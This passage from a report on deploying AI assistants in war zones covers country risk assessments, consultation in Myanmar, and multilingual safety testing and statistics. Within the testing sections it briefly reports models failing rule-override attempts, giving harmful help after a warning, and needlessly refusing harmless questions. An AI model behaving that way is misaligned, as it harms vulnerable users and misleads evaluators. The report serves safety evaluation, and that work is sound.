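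The ministry remains a Microsoft customer. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticises Microsoft for never examining the data and for not mentioning staff departures at Microsoft Israel. Microsoft did not say whether it had contributed to the surveillance or was only directly linked to it. None of the five measures offers remedy to the Palestinians whose calls the unit reportedly stored.

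An OECD example helps with the missing judgement. A company sells software for monitoring workers to a customer with a record of illegal union busting, and the customer uses it to dismiss organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to do harm, the software lacked safeguards, and the customer's record made abuse more likely. Cloud storage has many harmless uses, which helps Microsoft's case, but selling it to a military intelligence unit during a war carries an obvious risk. Whether Microsoft contributed to harm probably depends on what its employees knew about the unit's plans, which the company has not published.

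A developer selling an assistant to an army would face the same difficulty. A translation tool that helps a refugee read a clinic's form could also help an intelligence officer sort through intercepted calls, so the developer has to examine the customer. The Global Network Initiative's *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) recommends studying a government's human rights record and asking whether the company will have any meaningful way to prevent misuse. It also reports that civil society experts want companies to reserve the right to end a contract if the government violates its terms or international law.

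A government may refuse such terms. The US government designated Anthropic, developer of the assistant Claude, a "supply chain risk". The Global Network Initiative says this appears to have been largely a response to Anthropic's attempt to limit by contract how the government used its technology. Anthropic sued, and in September 2026 the Initiative expected the court decisions to help determine how far such limits can work. International guidance offers developers little help here. OECD Watch's *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* criticises the OECD for not addressing governments as users and possible abusers of AI.

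In the invented country, a contract with the army could also harm people who are never targets of surveillance. If northerners learn that the army uses the same assistant, many will stop asking it about wounds and safe roads, even if the developer keeps the two services completely separate.

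## Studying the country before release

The developer in the invented country could foresee many of the dangers by first finding out who owns the mobile network, which language the army has suppressed and what soldiers do with the phones they take. This kind of study, called a baseline assessment, covers a country's rights and conflict situation before a company releases a product there. *Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for ICT Companies* (Easterday, 2022) is a toolkit that sets out steps a technology company can follow. JustPeace Labs and BSR, the consultancy that assessed Facebook in Myanmar, published it with funding from Google and Meta.

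### Available in many countries at once

A company can release an assistant in dozens of countries by editing a list. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. In October 2025, OpenAI extended a cheaper subscription to 16 Asian countries at once, including Afghanistan, Myanmar and Sri Lanka (Nairametrics, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go plan to 16 new Asian countries*, 2025). A year earlier, Meta announced its assistant for 21 countries. It released the assistant in six that day and planned to add the other 15, including Libya, Sudan and Yemen, within weeks (full list in Engadget, *Meta AI will launch in six more countries today, including the UK*).

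These announcements do not show whether either company studied the countries privately, but they do show that companies treat countries differently when they have a reason to. OpenAI let subscribers in at least five of the 16 countries pay in local currency. Its list includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably for areas under Russian occupation. Meta left the European Union out of its expansion after saying that concerns about regulation would keep its multimodal AI (systems that handle images or sound as well as text) out of the bloc. Companies could hold a product back from Sudan in the same way while they study the war there.

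An assistant can also arrive inside an app that people already have. WhatsApp's *More ways to use Meta AI now available for more people* announced the assistant in English for more than a dozen new countries, including Malawi, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. *Tech and conflict*, Oribhabor's guide for the digital rights group Access Now, counts extending a service to customers in a new region as entering a market. By that definition, a company is deciding to enter a market when it adds a country to its list of supported countries or adds an assistant to a messaging app there, and somebody responsible for human rights should have to approve that decision.

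### Choosing countries for deeper study

No company can spend six months studying every country before every release. Easterday suggests that a company first study the product and how it could affect conflicts in general, then adapt the results to particular countries as needed. A developer could work out once how chat records, false answers and AI agents endanger people in a war, and use its time in each country to learn local facts.

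The starting list should be broad. The 61 countries and territories that the OECD places in its high and extreme fragility groups would be a reasonable core. Easterday's criteria would add occupied or disputed territories, places with widespread abuses and countries affected by a neighbour's war. When the company ranks these places, Easterday advises it to give heavy weight to deaths and signs of atrocities, and less weight than usual to the number of users. The toolkit describes a country at war where a company's free products are available, but which the company does not recognise as a formal market. The country therefore gets too little staff and money, which makes large-scale harm more likely. Facebook was in a similar position in Myanmar, where it had millions of users and no office.

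Easterday also warns against equating conflict with risk, since a company may play little part in a violent country where few people use its product. Usage figures can help identify such countries, but they can mislead because people who evade censorship with a VPN appear to be in another country, and several relatives may share one phone. Counting conversations in Burmese or Shan would find some of the users in Myanmar who are missing from these figures, but it would also include many emigrants.

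The countries at the top of the ranking need a full baseline assessment with consultation. For the others, companies could begin with a desk study and advice from a few people who know the country. Easterday tells companies not to devote all their resources to the worst cases, because quieter places can deteriorate quickly. Easterday also tells them to review the ranking at least quarterly, or monthly where the situation is volatile.

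A company could also avoid the work by leaving out difficult countries. Oribhabor cautions against using risk as a blanket reason to stay away, since people may then have to rely on less secure services. The guide is equally sceptical of companies that enter because a less scrupulous competitor otherwise would. It advises them to ask whether they can protect people there as well as they do elsewhere, and to include the cost of that protection in the cost of entry.

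### From findings to decisions

An assessor begins by analysing the conflict, using published research, company data and interviews. In the UNDP method that Easterday adapts, the assessor identifies the conflict's causes, triggers and actors, as well as "peace engines", the people, places and institutions that bring the sides together. In the invented country, a peace engine might be a radio station that broadcasts in both languages.

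The assessor then asks how each finding could affect people who use the assistant or people it describes. Otherwise, the research may not change the assistant. Each answer should lead to a test, a product change or a reason to delay the release, with a named employee responsible for it. If a finding leads to none of these, the assessor should record why.

| What to find out | Finding in the invented country | What the company does |
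|---|---|---|
| Parties and their aims | The army says it is fighting terrorists; the insurgents say they are defending their language | **Test:** ask who shelled a village in both languages and compare the answers |
| Groups at risk | Militias are hunting suspected informers | **Change:** stop the assistant from guessing whether a private person works for either side |
| Speech and surveillance laws | Police can demand chat records without a judge's approval | **Change:** keep conversations only briefly. **Wait** if the law requires local storage |
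| Media and internet access | The army cuts northern phone networks before an attack | **Test:** check whether answers about roads give the time of the latest report |
| Languages and scripts | Northerners write their language in two scripts | **Test:** run every safety question in both |
| Coming elections | The country votes in four months | **Change:** link voting questions to a source both sides trust. **Wait** until after the vote to add voice cloning |
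| Distributor | A general's family controls the network that would sell the assistant with mobile data | **Wait:** do not sell the bundle until the company has found another network |

Human Rights Myanmar's *Protecting Myanmar's HRDs in the digital age* (2026), a submission to the UN about human rights defenders (HRDs), describes the country's 2025 cybersecurity law. The law requires digital platforms to keep users' names, internet addresses, browsing logs and locations for at least three years, and lets the military demand this data without judicial oversight. A developer would need legal advice on whether the law covers a foreign assistant with no office in Myanmar. If opening an office would give the military power over the company, that is a good reason not to open one.

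The submission also reports that people can face extortion or arrest if soldiers inspecting phones at checkpoints find a VPN on theirs. An assistant that has learned mostly from advice written for safer countries may recommend a VPN to anyone who cannot open a news site. Developers should ask their assistant in Burmese how to read a blocked site and check whether it mentions the checkpoints.

Studying a country can show how an assistant might help people there. In Myanmar, military-controlled internet providers obstructed up to 93 percent of attempts to reach the websites of independent media and human rights defenders, according to Human Rights Myanmar. An assistant that searches the web from servers abroad might give people one of their few ways to get that reporting. The military has also forced providers to double the price of data since the coup, so a text-only version would reach more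 people than one with many images.

Choosing a distributor is harder. In 2026 campaigners asked the Japanese companies KDDI and Sumitomo to end their partnership with MPT, a military-controlled telecom operator. A spokesperson for Justice For Myanmar calls MPT "a key part of the military's digital architecture of control" in Mizzima's *Civil society groups urge companies to cut ties with MPT*. A deal to offer an assistant through MPT without data charges would help poor users, but it would also attract customers to a company that campaigners accuse of helping the army find and kill civilians. The developer could refuse the deal and still make the assistant available in Myanmar.

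### Whom to consult

Published sources seldom cover what people will ask an assistant or what they will do with the answer, so the assessor has to talk to them. Easterday recommends hearing from rural communities, ethnic and political groups, marginalised people, women and girls, and emigrants. A developer also needs people who know which wrong answers could kill someone, such as nurses, bus drivers and mine-clearance workers.

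If the company recruits participants through the messaging app, it will hear only from users, as Facebook did in its Sri Lankan focus groups. Interviewers can find non-users through clinics, markets and local radio. They need to plan around rainy seasons that close roads and customs that keep women out of public meetings. In a separate discussion led by a woman, participants may say things they would not say in front of the village head. Refugees need their own interviews because their questions will be about borders, documents and relatives left behind.

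Many of these people will never have used an assistant, so they would probably have little to say if asked a general question about the dangers of AI. The interviewer could read out several of the assistant's actual answers in the participant's language and ask what a neighbour would do after hearing each one. Participants should have an independent interpreter, because one from the army's side of the conflict might soften what northerners say or frighten them into silence.

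Easterday expects security concerns to lead companies to speak mostly to representatives rather than to the people at risk. Representatives can often speak more safely, but the easiest ones to find are English-speaking staff of organisations in the capital, who may know little about a distant village. Neutral sources may not exist, so the assessor should compare accounts from different sides and recognise that the company's local employees have their own place in the conflict.

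The toolkit advises companies to plan how to contact armed groups safely and impartially, often through a third party, and to consider whether dealing with a group would strengthen it or make it seem legitimate. In the invented country, the developer could avoid direct contact with the insurgents by asking an aid organisation that already negotiates with them whether they punish people for having the assistant on their phones.

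To protect participants from reprisals, interviewers should record only the names they need, let participants choose where to meet and tell them if people from the other side will attend. Reprisals can also follow publication. Easterday points out that a company can endanger someone merely by revealing that it knows a fact. If only four families saw soldiers search phones for the assistant, one sentence about the search in a public report could expose them all. The company should later tell participants what it changed because of their advice, through whatever channel they consider safe.

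### Paying for local work

Local groups reasonably complain that technology companies rely on them for work the companies should do themselves. People in Myanmar made this complaint about Facebook in 2018. An AI assistant could create even more unpaid work, because somebody has to translate test questions, explain local insults and judge hundreds of answers.

According to Easterday, companies typically reimburse expenses or make a nominal donation to an organisation the participant chooses, partly to protect the independence of the people they consult. That is fair for an hour's interview, but not for a week of grading answers in a language that none of the developer's employees can read. Grading is skilled work, and the developer should pay professional rates for it whatever the results show.

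The worry about independence is still justified, since a group that depends on a developer for its running costs may hesitate to criticise it. Easterday recommends drawing long-term support from several sources and disclosing them. Companies could pay into a common fund that outsiders manage, and their contracts should leave local groups free to publish criticism.

In some countries, paying advisers puts them at risk. Human Rights Myanmar's *AI undermines cultural life in Myanmar* says the counter-terrorism law allows the authorities to track transactions and identify donors to the pro-democracy movement, and that mobile money services reportedly help find them. A 2022 law also makes it a crime to run an unregistered non-governmental organisation. A transfer from a foreign AI company could therefore draw the authorities' attention to an adviser. An organisation abroad may be able to pay more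 safely, but the recipient should decide whether to take the risk.

### When people inside the country cannot speak safely

Meta cited the danger to participants as a reason for caution about an independent assessment in Ethiopia. In Myanmar that danger is severe. Human Rights Myanmar's *The effect of digital repression on transitional justice in Myanmar* describes a system that combines a database of suspects with street cameras and monitoring of internet traffic. The military reportedly uses it to locate journalists and other civil society workers, so an assessor should not ask someone to travel to an interview. Even a secure messaging app could get the person into trouble if a soldier finds it.

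The company can still learn a great deal by interviewing refugees and recent emigrants, consulting independent experts, and working through aid organisations or embassies that already have safe contacts. Using testimony that other investigators have published can spare survivors another interview. Speakers of the relevant languages can test the assistant from abroad, because the model makes the same mistakes wherever it is used.

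A company that consults emigrants and intermediaries instead of residents loses knowledge of daily life. A refugee who left two years ago may not know the current price of data, the newest word for an informer or which app soldiers look for this month. People who fled may also differ politically from those who stayed, and intermediaries will pass on what seems important to them. Easterday therefore treats emigrants as an addition to local voices, never a replacement. The assessment should name the groups the company could not consult. If those groups would suffer most from a mistake, the company has a reason to release a more limited product, such as an assistant without agent features.

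### What groups in Myanmar want from AI companies

Human Rights Myanmar has made the requests most directly relevant to assistants, in submissions to UN bodies. In *Risks of creative AI in Myanmar*, it asks AI companies to begin assessments before deployment and to consult independent experts on whether a new application could fuel serious abuses. It complains that companies that do assess risks often consult people mainly in richer countries. It also asks governments to make AI companies publish their training data sources and their moderation rules for each region, and calls for companies to pause or alter any system in Myanmar that enables surveillance or repression.

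In its 2026 submission on human rights defenders, Human Rights Myanmar calls for laws requiring technology companies to assess their effects in Myanmar specifically and publish the results. In its submission on cultural life, it asks for yearly published assessments of how algorithms affect minorities and dissidents, and for a fund to support people harmed by AI. Yearly publication would have prevented the long silence that followed the Sri Lanka assessment, but describing how a company protects dissidents could also help the military get around those protections.

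Human Rights Myanmar does not want companies simply to leave. It criticises those that use sanctions as a blanket justification for excluding independent media and human rights defenders, and objects to the loss of satellite internet in communities that the military had already cut off. These are one organisation's priorities, and a Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh or a farmer in Sudan might care more about a working translation tool than about published training data. This is a further reason to consult people in each country.

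Its most original proposal is that companies adopt "sunset clauses", which would require them to review and reapprove each AI system at regular intervals, using fresh evidence of its effects. This suits assistants because the developer can replace the model and the war around its users can change. The company would need to decide in advance what happens if a review is late. Switching the assistant off automatically could deprive people of medical advice during a siege, so it might be better to block new features until the review is complete.

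### When to repeat the study

A regular review will not catch a coup that happens the week after it. *Respecting Human Rights in Conflict Regions*, an academic article, argues that companies face escalating and largely unpredictable human rights risks once they become involved in a conflict. The company therefore also needs a list of events that require a new study, whatever the calendar says:

| Event | What to study again |
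|---|---|
| Coup | Who can now demand data, who controls the distributor, and whether earlier participants are in danger |
| Outbreak of fighting | Which groups and places are at risk, and whether answers about roads, shelter and wounds are still safe |
| Approaching election | Rumours about voting, threats to journalists and likely internet shutdowns |
| New language | Which groups the assistant will now reach, and how well it understands them |
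| Voice feature | Who may overhear a conversation, and what happens to the recordings |
| Agent feature | What a soldier holding somebody's unlocked phone could make the assistant do |

A country study should cover elections, even where the result is not in doubt. Human Rights Myanmar's *The impact of digital platforms on Myanmar's media during the 2025–6 elections* (2026) reports that 69 percent of media said threats against them worsened as the vote approached. The finding concerns social media, but journalists under threat may also use an assistant to check a source or translate a document, and their chat records would be useful to the people threatening them.

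After a coup or an outbreak of fighting, the company may have only days to assess the risks. Easterday considers a full impact assessment too slow in such a crisis and recommends a rapid one, which is much easier if the company already has a baseline and people it can call. Product changes are easier to anticipate than crises, but they are also easier to overlook, because the engineers who add a voice feature may not know that it will reach a war zone. Easterday suggests asking product teams to flag any new feature that will be available in a listed country. In the invented country, the product team should have flagged the assistant when the app's owner first asked for it, months before the launch date.

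## Testing the model in low-resource languages

The country study gives the developer in the invented country a list of things to test, but translating the questions won't be enough. A model that answers badly in a language usually has weaker safeguards in that language too. The software used to grade replies may also be less reliable in that language, so the developer can easily miss the failures it is looking for.

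### Why quality and safety fall together

Language models learn from text, and many languages have little of it online. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (2025) counts 23 datasets covering 42 African languages and totaling 18 gigabytes. A single collection of English web pages can be more than a thousand times larger. Developers also train models on ordinary web pages that such counts leave out, so the total amount of African-language training text is more than 18 gigabytes, but still far less than the amount of English. The shortage also varies by language. All ten of the older language models that the survey compares covered Amharic, but only about half covered Tigrinya.

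Before a model processes a message, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, or tokens. Developers build the tokenizer's list of pieces from sample text that is mostly in English and other well-supported languages. A common English word is therefore often a single token, while an Amharic word may break into nine. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured this for the tokenizer that GPT-5 uses:

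| Language | Script | Tokens per word | Compared with English | Words that fit in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.22 | 1.00 | 105,108 |
| Swahili | Latin | 1.87 | 1.54 | 68,386 |
| Oromo | Latin | 2.56 | 2.10 | 50,020 |
| Tigrinya | Ethiopic | 8.27 | 6.79 | 15,471 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 14,272 |

Somide treats the ratios as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning. This probably overstates the cost, because Amharic often puts into one word what English spreads over several. For example, *alayehutim* means "I did not see him". The difference for a whole message is therefore smaller than the difference per word, though still large.

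Extra tokens make replies slower and more expensive. They also reduce how much text a model can take into account at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the app may drop the oldest messages, and a woman who mentioned at the start that she was pregnant may get advice about medicines that ignores her pregnancy. A deployer with a large bill for Amharic may also switch to a smaller, cheaper model, which is likely to be worse at Amharic.

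Researchers disagree about whether the extra tokens make answers less accurate. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, languages with more tokens per word had lower scores, although only 12 of these results were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Somide found no such link for GPT-4o across 15 languages. Wolof, which needs few tokens, scored 37.0 percent on average, while Amharic, which needs more, scored 59.3 percent. The amount of training text is more likely to be the main cause, because languages with little text tend to have both low scores and inefficient tokenizers, but neither study measured the amount of text directly. If so, a better tokenizer would lower the cost of running an assistant in Amharic but do little to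 make its answers more accurate.

Developers also train models, mostly on English examples, to decline harmful requests and respond carefully to sensitive ones. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) attributes poor multilingual safety largely to this reliance on English and to weak evaluation. Some of the training carries over to other languages because models connect words with similar meanings across languages, but this is less reliable in a language the model knows poorly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can become less effective in other languages, particularly those with few resources.

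A safety dataset described as multilingual may still cover a particular language poorly. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited such datasets language by language and found no examples about self-harm or sexual content written by native speakers in the African languages they studied. Someone who hints at suicide through a local idiom may therefore be using words that the developer never trained or tested the model to recognise.

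Many assistants also use a classifier, which is separate software that checks requests or replies and blocks dangerous ones. It needs examples labelled by people who know the language. Without enough of them, it can miss a threat in Tigrinya, as Meta's moderation probably did in 2021, or block a question about cleaning a bullet wound because the question contains the word for "bullet".

Quality and safety do not always improve at the same speed. A model that can barely write a language is of little use to a propagandist working in it, so the danger may be greatest when the model has become fluent but its safeguards have not caught up. A developer that improves its model's answers in the northern language should therefore repeat the safety tests before releasing the new version.

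### Scripts, encodings and dialects

Computers store each character as a number. Zawgyi, the Burmese encoding that most phones in Myanmar used in 2018, uses some of the same numbers as Unicode for different shapes, and it stores some signs in the order they appear on screen. A Zawgyi message can look correct on the sender's phone but reach the model as a string of misspelt words. The model's Unicode reply may then look garbled on the same phone. Software can detect Zawgyi and convert it, but detection is less reliable for messages of only two or three words.

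Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers, states that Claude works in most languages "that use standard Unicode characters" and recommends native scripts over transliteration. Users will not always write this way. Many Sri Lankans type Sinhala in Latin letters, and people with old phones may not know which encoding their phones use. Testers should therefore send messages from the phones and keyboards that people use, and check the replies on the same phones.

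Amharic and Tigrinya share the Ethiopic script, in which a character usually stands for a consonant plus a vowel. A tokenizer that lacks these characters has to break each one into the bytes used to store it, normally three. A larger list of tokens can reduce this problem. Gemma 4, a Google model with such a list, needs only 2.47 times as many tokens per word for Amharic as for English, according to Somide.

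Because Tigrinya and Amharic share a script, a model may also mistake Tigrinya for Amharic and answer in the wrong language. After the war in Tigray, a Tigrayan could take a reply in Amharic as an insult as well as a mistake. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a study by government AI safety institutes, found that models similarly mixed Malay and Cantonese with related languages.

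Even a good test of a national language can leave out the people at greatest risk. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,920 Burmese items built with native speakers. It covers standard Burmese and excludes dialects such as Rakhine. It also doesn't cover the Rohingya's own language. Its instructions to the models are in formal Burmese, which can differ a great deal from what people say or type to friends. A company's assistant could score very well on this benchmark, and the company could still know almost nothing about how it would treat a villager in Rakhine State.

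### What current models get right

Models have improved quickly at answering factual questions. Lundin and colleagues used questions from *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of human-translated tests in 17 African languages. On average, the models scored 30 percentage points lower in African languages than in English. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 75.6 percent in African languages, about 83 percent of its English score of 90.6 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's newest general model reached 98.5 percent of its English score in Yoruba. The two tests use different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large for the different questions to explain.

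| Language | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% of its English score | Anthropic |
| Swahili | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% of its English score | Anthropic |
| Yoruba | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% of its English score | Anthropic |
| Yoruba | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.0% of its English score | Anthropic |
| Burmese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.35 out of 100, adjusted for guessing | Aung and colleagues |
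| Burmese | GPT-5 | 66.46 out of 100, adjusted for guessing | Aung and colleagues |
| Swahili | GPT-4o (2024) | 74.4% correct, average of three tests | Somide |
| Oromo | GPT-4o (2024) | 62.8% correct, average of three tests | Somide |
| Amharic | GPT-4o (2024) | 59.3% correct, average of three tests | Somide |

Fable scores less than one percent lower in Swahili than in English, while Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, scores six percent lower. This supports the worry that deployers who choose a model on price may get one that works less well in low-resource languages. Anthropic also ran both models at their highest effort setting, which a company offering a free assistant may not want to pay for.

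GPT-5 scored almost 15 points higher than GPT-4o in Burmese. Aung and colleagues report a gap of about 18 points between the best commercial model and the best open-weight one, but that comparison excludes models that reason at length before answering. One such model, the largest open-weight Qwen 3, scored 66.39 in their results, almost the same as GPT-5. Models small enough to run on a clinic's own computer did far worse, with a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scoring 20.56.

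Most of these tests measure understanding, but an assistant also has to write. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found Gemini 2.0 nearly as good in Swahili and Amharic as in English at identifying the topic of a text. Translation into African languages was much harder for the models, because they had to write the language as well as understand it. A model might therefore understand a question about a wound but give a confusing answer.

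Published results are most limited for the languages where they matter most. Anthropic gives no individual score for Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo, Sinhala or Tamil, and advises developers to test the languages relevant to their own use. This advice is sensible, but it leaves testing to deployers, who may have no one who can read the model's replies.

### What the safety tests show

There is much less evidence about unsafe replies. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a 2025 review of nearly 300 publications, in which Yong and colleagues found that the language gap in safety research was persistent and growing. The paper also criticizes researchers for tending to treat African languages as part of a general "low-resource" group. A result for that group could be based mostly on Swahili and be unreliable for Tigrinya.

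The most useful recent comparison is a joint exercise by government institutes, led by Singapore with partners including Japan, Kenya and Britain. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's rules. People judged whether each reply was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1 percent of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's, but Vij and colleagues did not reveal which model was which.

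The two models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, within about 10 to 15 percent. In Swahili, they differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm, and at least one of them gave acceptable replies to only about half of the attempts to override its rules. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in the other languages.

These results come from older models and mostly from one run per language, so they do not show how often Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 would fail in Swahili. The kinds of failure are more informative than the rates. In Swahili and several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave some of the harmful help anyway. A Telugu prompt about a private person in Yokohama produced nonsense, followed by an English biography of the actress Reese Witherspoon. Such a reply might count as safe because it reveals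 nothing private, but a similar reply would endanger someone who asked about a bleeding wound.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports more recent tests, done before the model's release that September. They covered harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. With the safety instructions Anthropic uses on its own website, 99.53 percent of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless, and it needlessly refused 0.34 percent of harmless requests. Without those instructions, the share of harmless replies to harmful requests fell to 94.67 percent, but the needless refusals disappeared.

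A deployer that writes its own instructions, such as the messaging app, cannot assume that the rate on Anthropic's website applies to its product. It has to test the model with the settings that its users will get.

Anthropic publishes only the combined result for the seven languages, which could conceal a high failure rate in one of them. If each language had the same number of prompts, an overall failure rate of 0.47 percent could mean 3.3 percent in one language and zero in the other six. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out. The seven also include none of the main languages of Myanmar, Ethiopia or Sri Lanka. Anthropic tested the model's knowledge in 42 languages, so it could have included more languages in this test.

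For every language the company offers, a better system card would list the number of test prompts, the shares of harmful replies and needless refusals, and whether native speakers had checked the results. An empty row would also be useful, because it would show deployers that nobody had tested the model in Tigrinya, for example.

### Writing the questions

Translated English tests are cheap and easy to compare, but they include situations foreign to speakers of the target language. In the joint exercise, some prompts mentioned Japanese media figures unknown to testers elsewhere. Another prompt tested whether the model would help copy a poem by T.S. Eliot, but his copyright had already expired in Canada, where the people judging the Cantonese replies lived. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture. Aung and colleagues had to retranslate several existing Burmese datasets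 because the first translations were poor.

The developer in the invented country should instead give native speakers a situation and let them write the question. A bus driver who needs to know whether the eastern road is open will use the local name for the road, and perhaps a euphemism for the militia. The developer can then translate these questions into English and compare the answers. If the English answer is good and the one in the northern language is dangerous, the language is the problem. If both are dangerous, the model probably lacks the facts or the judgement.

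The test questions should come from the country study. Every harmful request should have a harmless one that resembles it, because otherwise a model that refuses everything will get a perfect safety score.

| Subject | The assistant should help with | The assistant should decline or qualify | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | How to find out who last checked a road | Declaring a road clear of mines | An old report presented as current |
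| Wounds | First aid when no clinic is open | Guessing a drug dose without vital facts | A needless refusal, or a mistranslated amount |
| Informers | What to do about a false accusation | Judging whether a named neighbour is an informer | A guess from the person's name or village |
| Attacks | Summarising what each side says | Stating an unchecked claim as fact | Different blame in different languages |
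| Checkpoints | Protecting private messages | Helping someone search another person's phone | Advice that could get the user arrested |
| Hatred | Explaining an insult to a victim | Writing abuse against an ethnic group | A missed local slur, or a refusal to explain it |

Some tests should be conversations rather than single questions. Onuoha and colleagues cite evidence that safeguards work better against a single harmful request than over several turns. Ordinary users also reveal important facts gradually, so a tester could mention a child's age in one message and ask about medicine five messages later. Test conversations in Ethiopic script should be long enough to show what the app does when they exceed the model's context window.

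Testers should ask the model each question in every script and common dialect, and repeat it several times because the answers may vary. They should record garbled replies, replies in the wrong language and needless refusals separately from harmful replies. The joint exercise had to add a "not applicable" label for replies that fit neither "safe" nor "unsafe". In a war zone, "no usable answer" would be a more informative label, and it would count as a failure whenever the question was harmless.

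### Who should judge the replies

A fluent speaker can tell whether an answer is grammatical but may not know whether it could get somebody killed. A nurse should check answers about wounds, and a mine-clearance worker should check answers about roads. The developer needs raters from both the north and the capital, and from any minority that lives among them, to check answers about disputed events and insults.

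Agreement among raters is reassuring only if they come from different backgrounds. The native speakers who checked the Burmese benchmark agreed on translation quality more than 99 percent of the time. They were aged 18 to 25 and mostly students on international programmes. Such a group can judge grammar, but its members could all consider a phrase harmless when an older farmer from another region would hear a threat in it.

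Raters should work separately and without knowing which model wrote each answer. The developer should report their judgements both by community and overall. Suppose northern raters find 12 percent of answers about the fighting dangerous or insulting and southern raters find 3 percent. An average of 7.5 percent would describe neither group's experience. The developer should ask the northern raters what problems they saw, and should not let a southern majority outvote them on whether a word is a slur against northerners.

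This work is manageable. If 300 questions are each asked in two scripts, and a rater needs five minutes for each of the 600 replies, one rater can finish in 50 hours. Four raters working in parallel could finish within the three weeks before launch, but finding them safely and writing the questions would have to start much earlier.

Cultural differences can also make refusals harder to recognise. Vij and colleagues found that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which would be impolite. A rater or program that searches for the equivalent of "I cannot help" will miss these refusals and understate how often the assistant turns away people with a legitimate question.

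### How much a clean result proves

If the model passes all 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, it would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of passing every test. Statisticians therefore treat 1 percent as the upper limit, with 95 percent confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

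If 300 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. If people in the north have 50,000 conversations a day on the subjects tested, there could be up to 500 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. Reducing the upper limit to 50 a day would take 3,000 tests without a failure.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

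- **The tests resemble real use.** Questions that experts write to find weaknesses will usually be harder than ordinary ones, so the developer needs a second set that reflects what people commonly ask.
- **The tests are independent.** If the 300 tests are ten versions each of 30 questions, they may be worth little more than 30 tests, which would raise the upper limit to about 10 percent.
- **The raters notice every failure.** A missed error makes the model look safer than it is.
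- **The product stays the same.** A new model or new instructions from the app's owner would require new tests.

Dividing the tests among groups also makes the result for each group less certain. If the 300 tests cover two scripts and three dialects equally, each of the six combinations gets only 50. Even if the model passes all 50, its true failure rate for that combination could be as high as about 6 percent. The developer should therefore decide before testing which groups need their own result and give each of them enough tests.

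### Correcting for an automated judge

Most companies cannot pay people to read 3,000 replies in every language, so they use another model as a judge. Vij and colleagues compared such a judge with human raters and found disagreement on more than 5 percent of replies in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, followed by Telugu at 15.0 percent. Swahili, which has much less text available than Japanese, was not among the six, so the amount of text available in a language is a poor guide to how well a judge will work in it. The judge's most common mistake was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

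A company can correct for such mistakes if it knows how often they happen. Suppose human raters find that the judge catches 60 percent of harmful northern-language replies and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. In the full test it flags 8 percent of all replies. These flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

0.08 = 0.60 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

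(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.55, or about 5.5 percent.

In 1,000 replies, this would mean approximately:

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 33 | 22 | 55 |
| Harmless replies | 47 | 898 | 945 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The judge overstates the failure rate here, but it also accepts 22 harmful replies. If the company fixed only what the judge flagged, it would spend more than half its effort on false alarms and miss those 22 replies.

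The correction assumes that the human raters are right and that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the full test as in the sample the raters checked. It is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless replies instead of 5 percent, the true failure rate is 8.8 percent, but if it wrongly flags 7 percent, the true rate is only 1.9 percent. Raters would have to check about 460 harmless replies to measure the false-alarm rate to within two percentage points. If the main test has only 300 replies, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about zero to 11 percent because of sampling error alone.

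For these reasons, the developer has to measure the judge's errors separately in each language, and preferably for each kind of harm. Human raters must also check a random sample of the replies the judge accepted. Checking only the flagged replies removes false alarms cheaply, but it doesn't find the failures the judge missed. If raters confirmed no failures among the flagged replies from 300 tests, and the judge catches only 60 percent of harmful replies, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.7 percent rather than 1 percent. At 50,000 conversations a day, that would allow more than 800 failures daily.

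## Users who cannot read well

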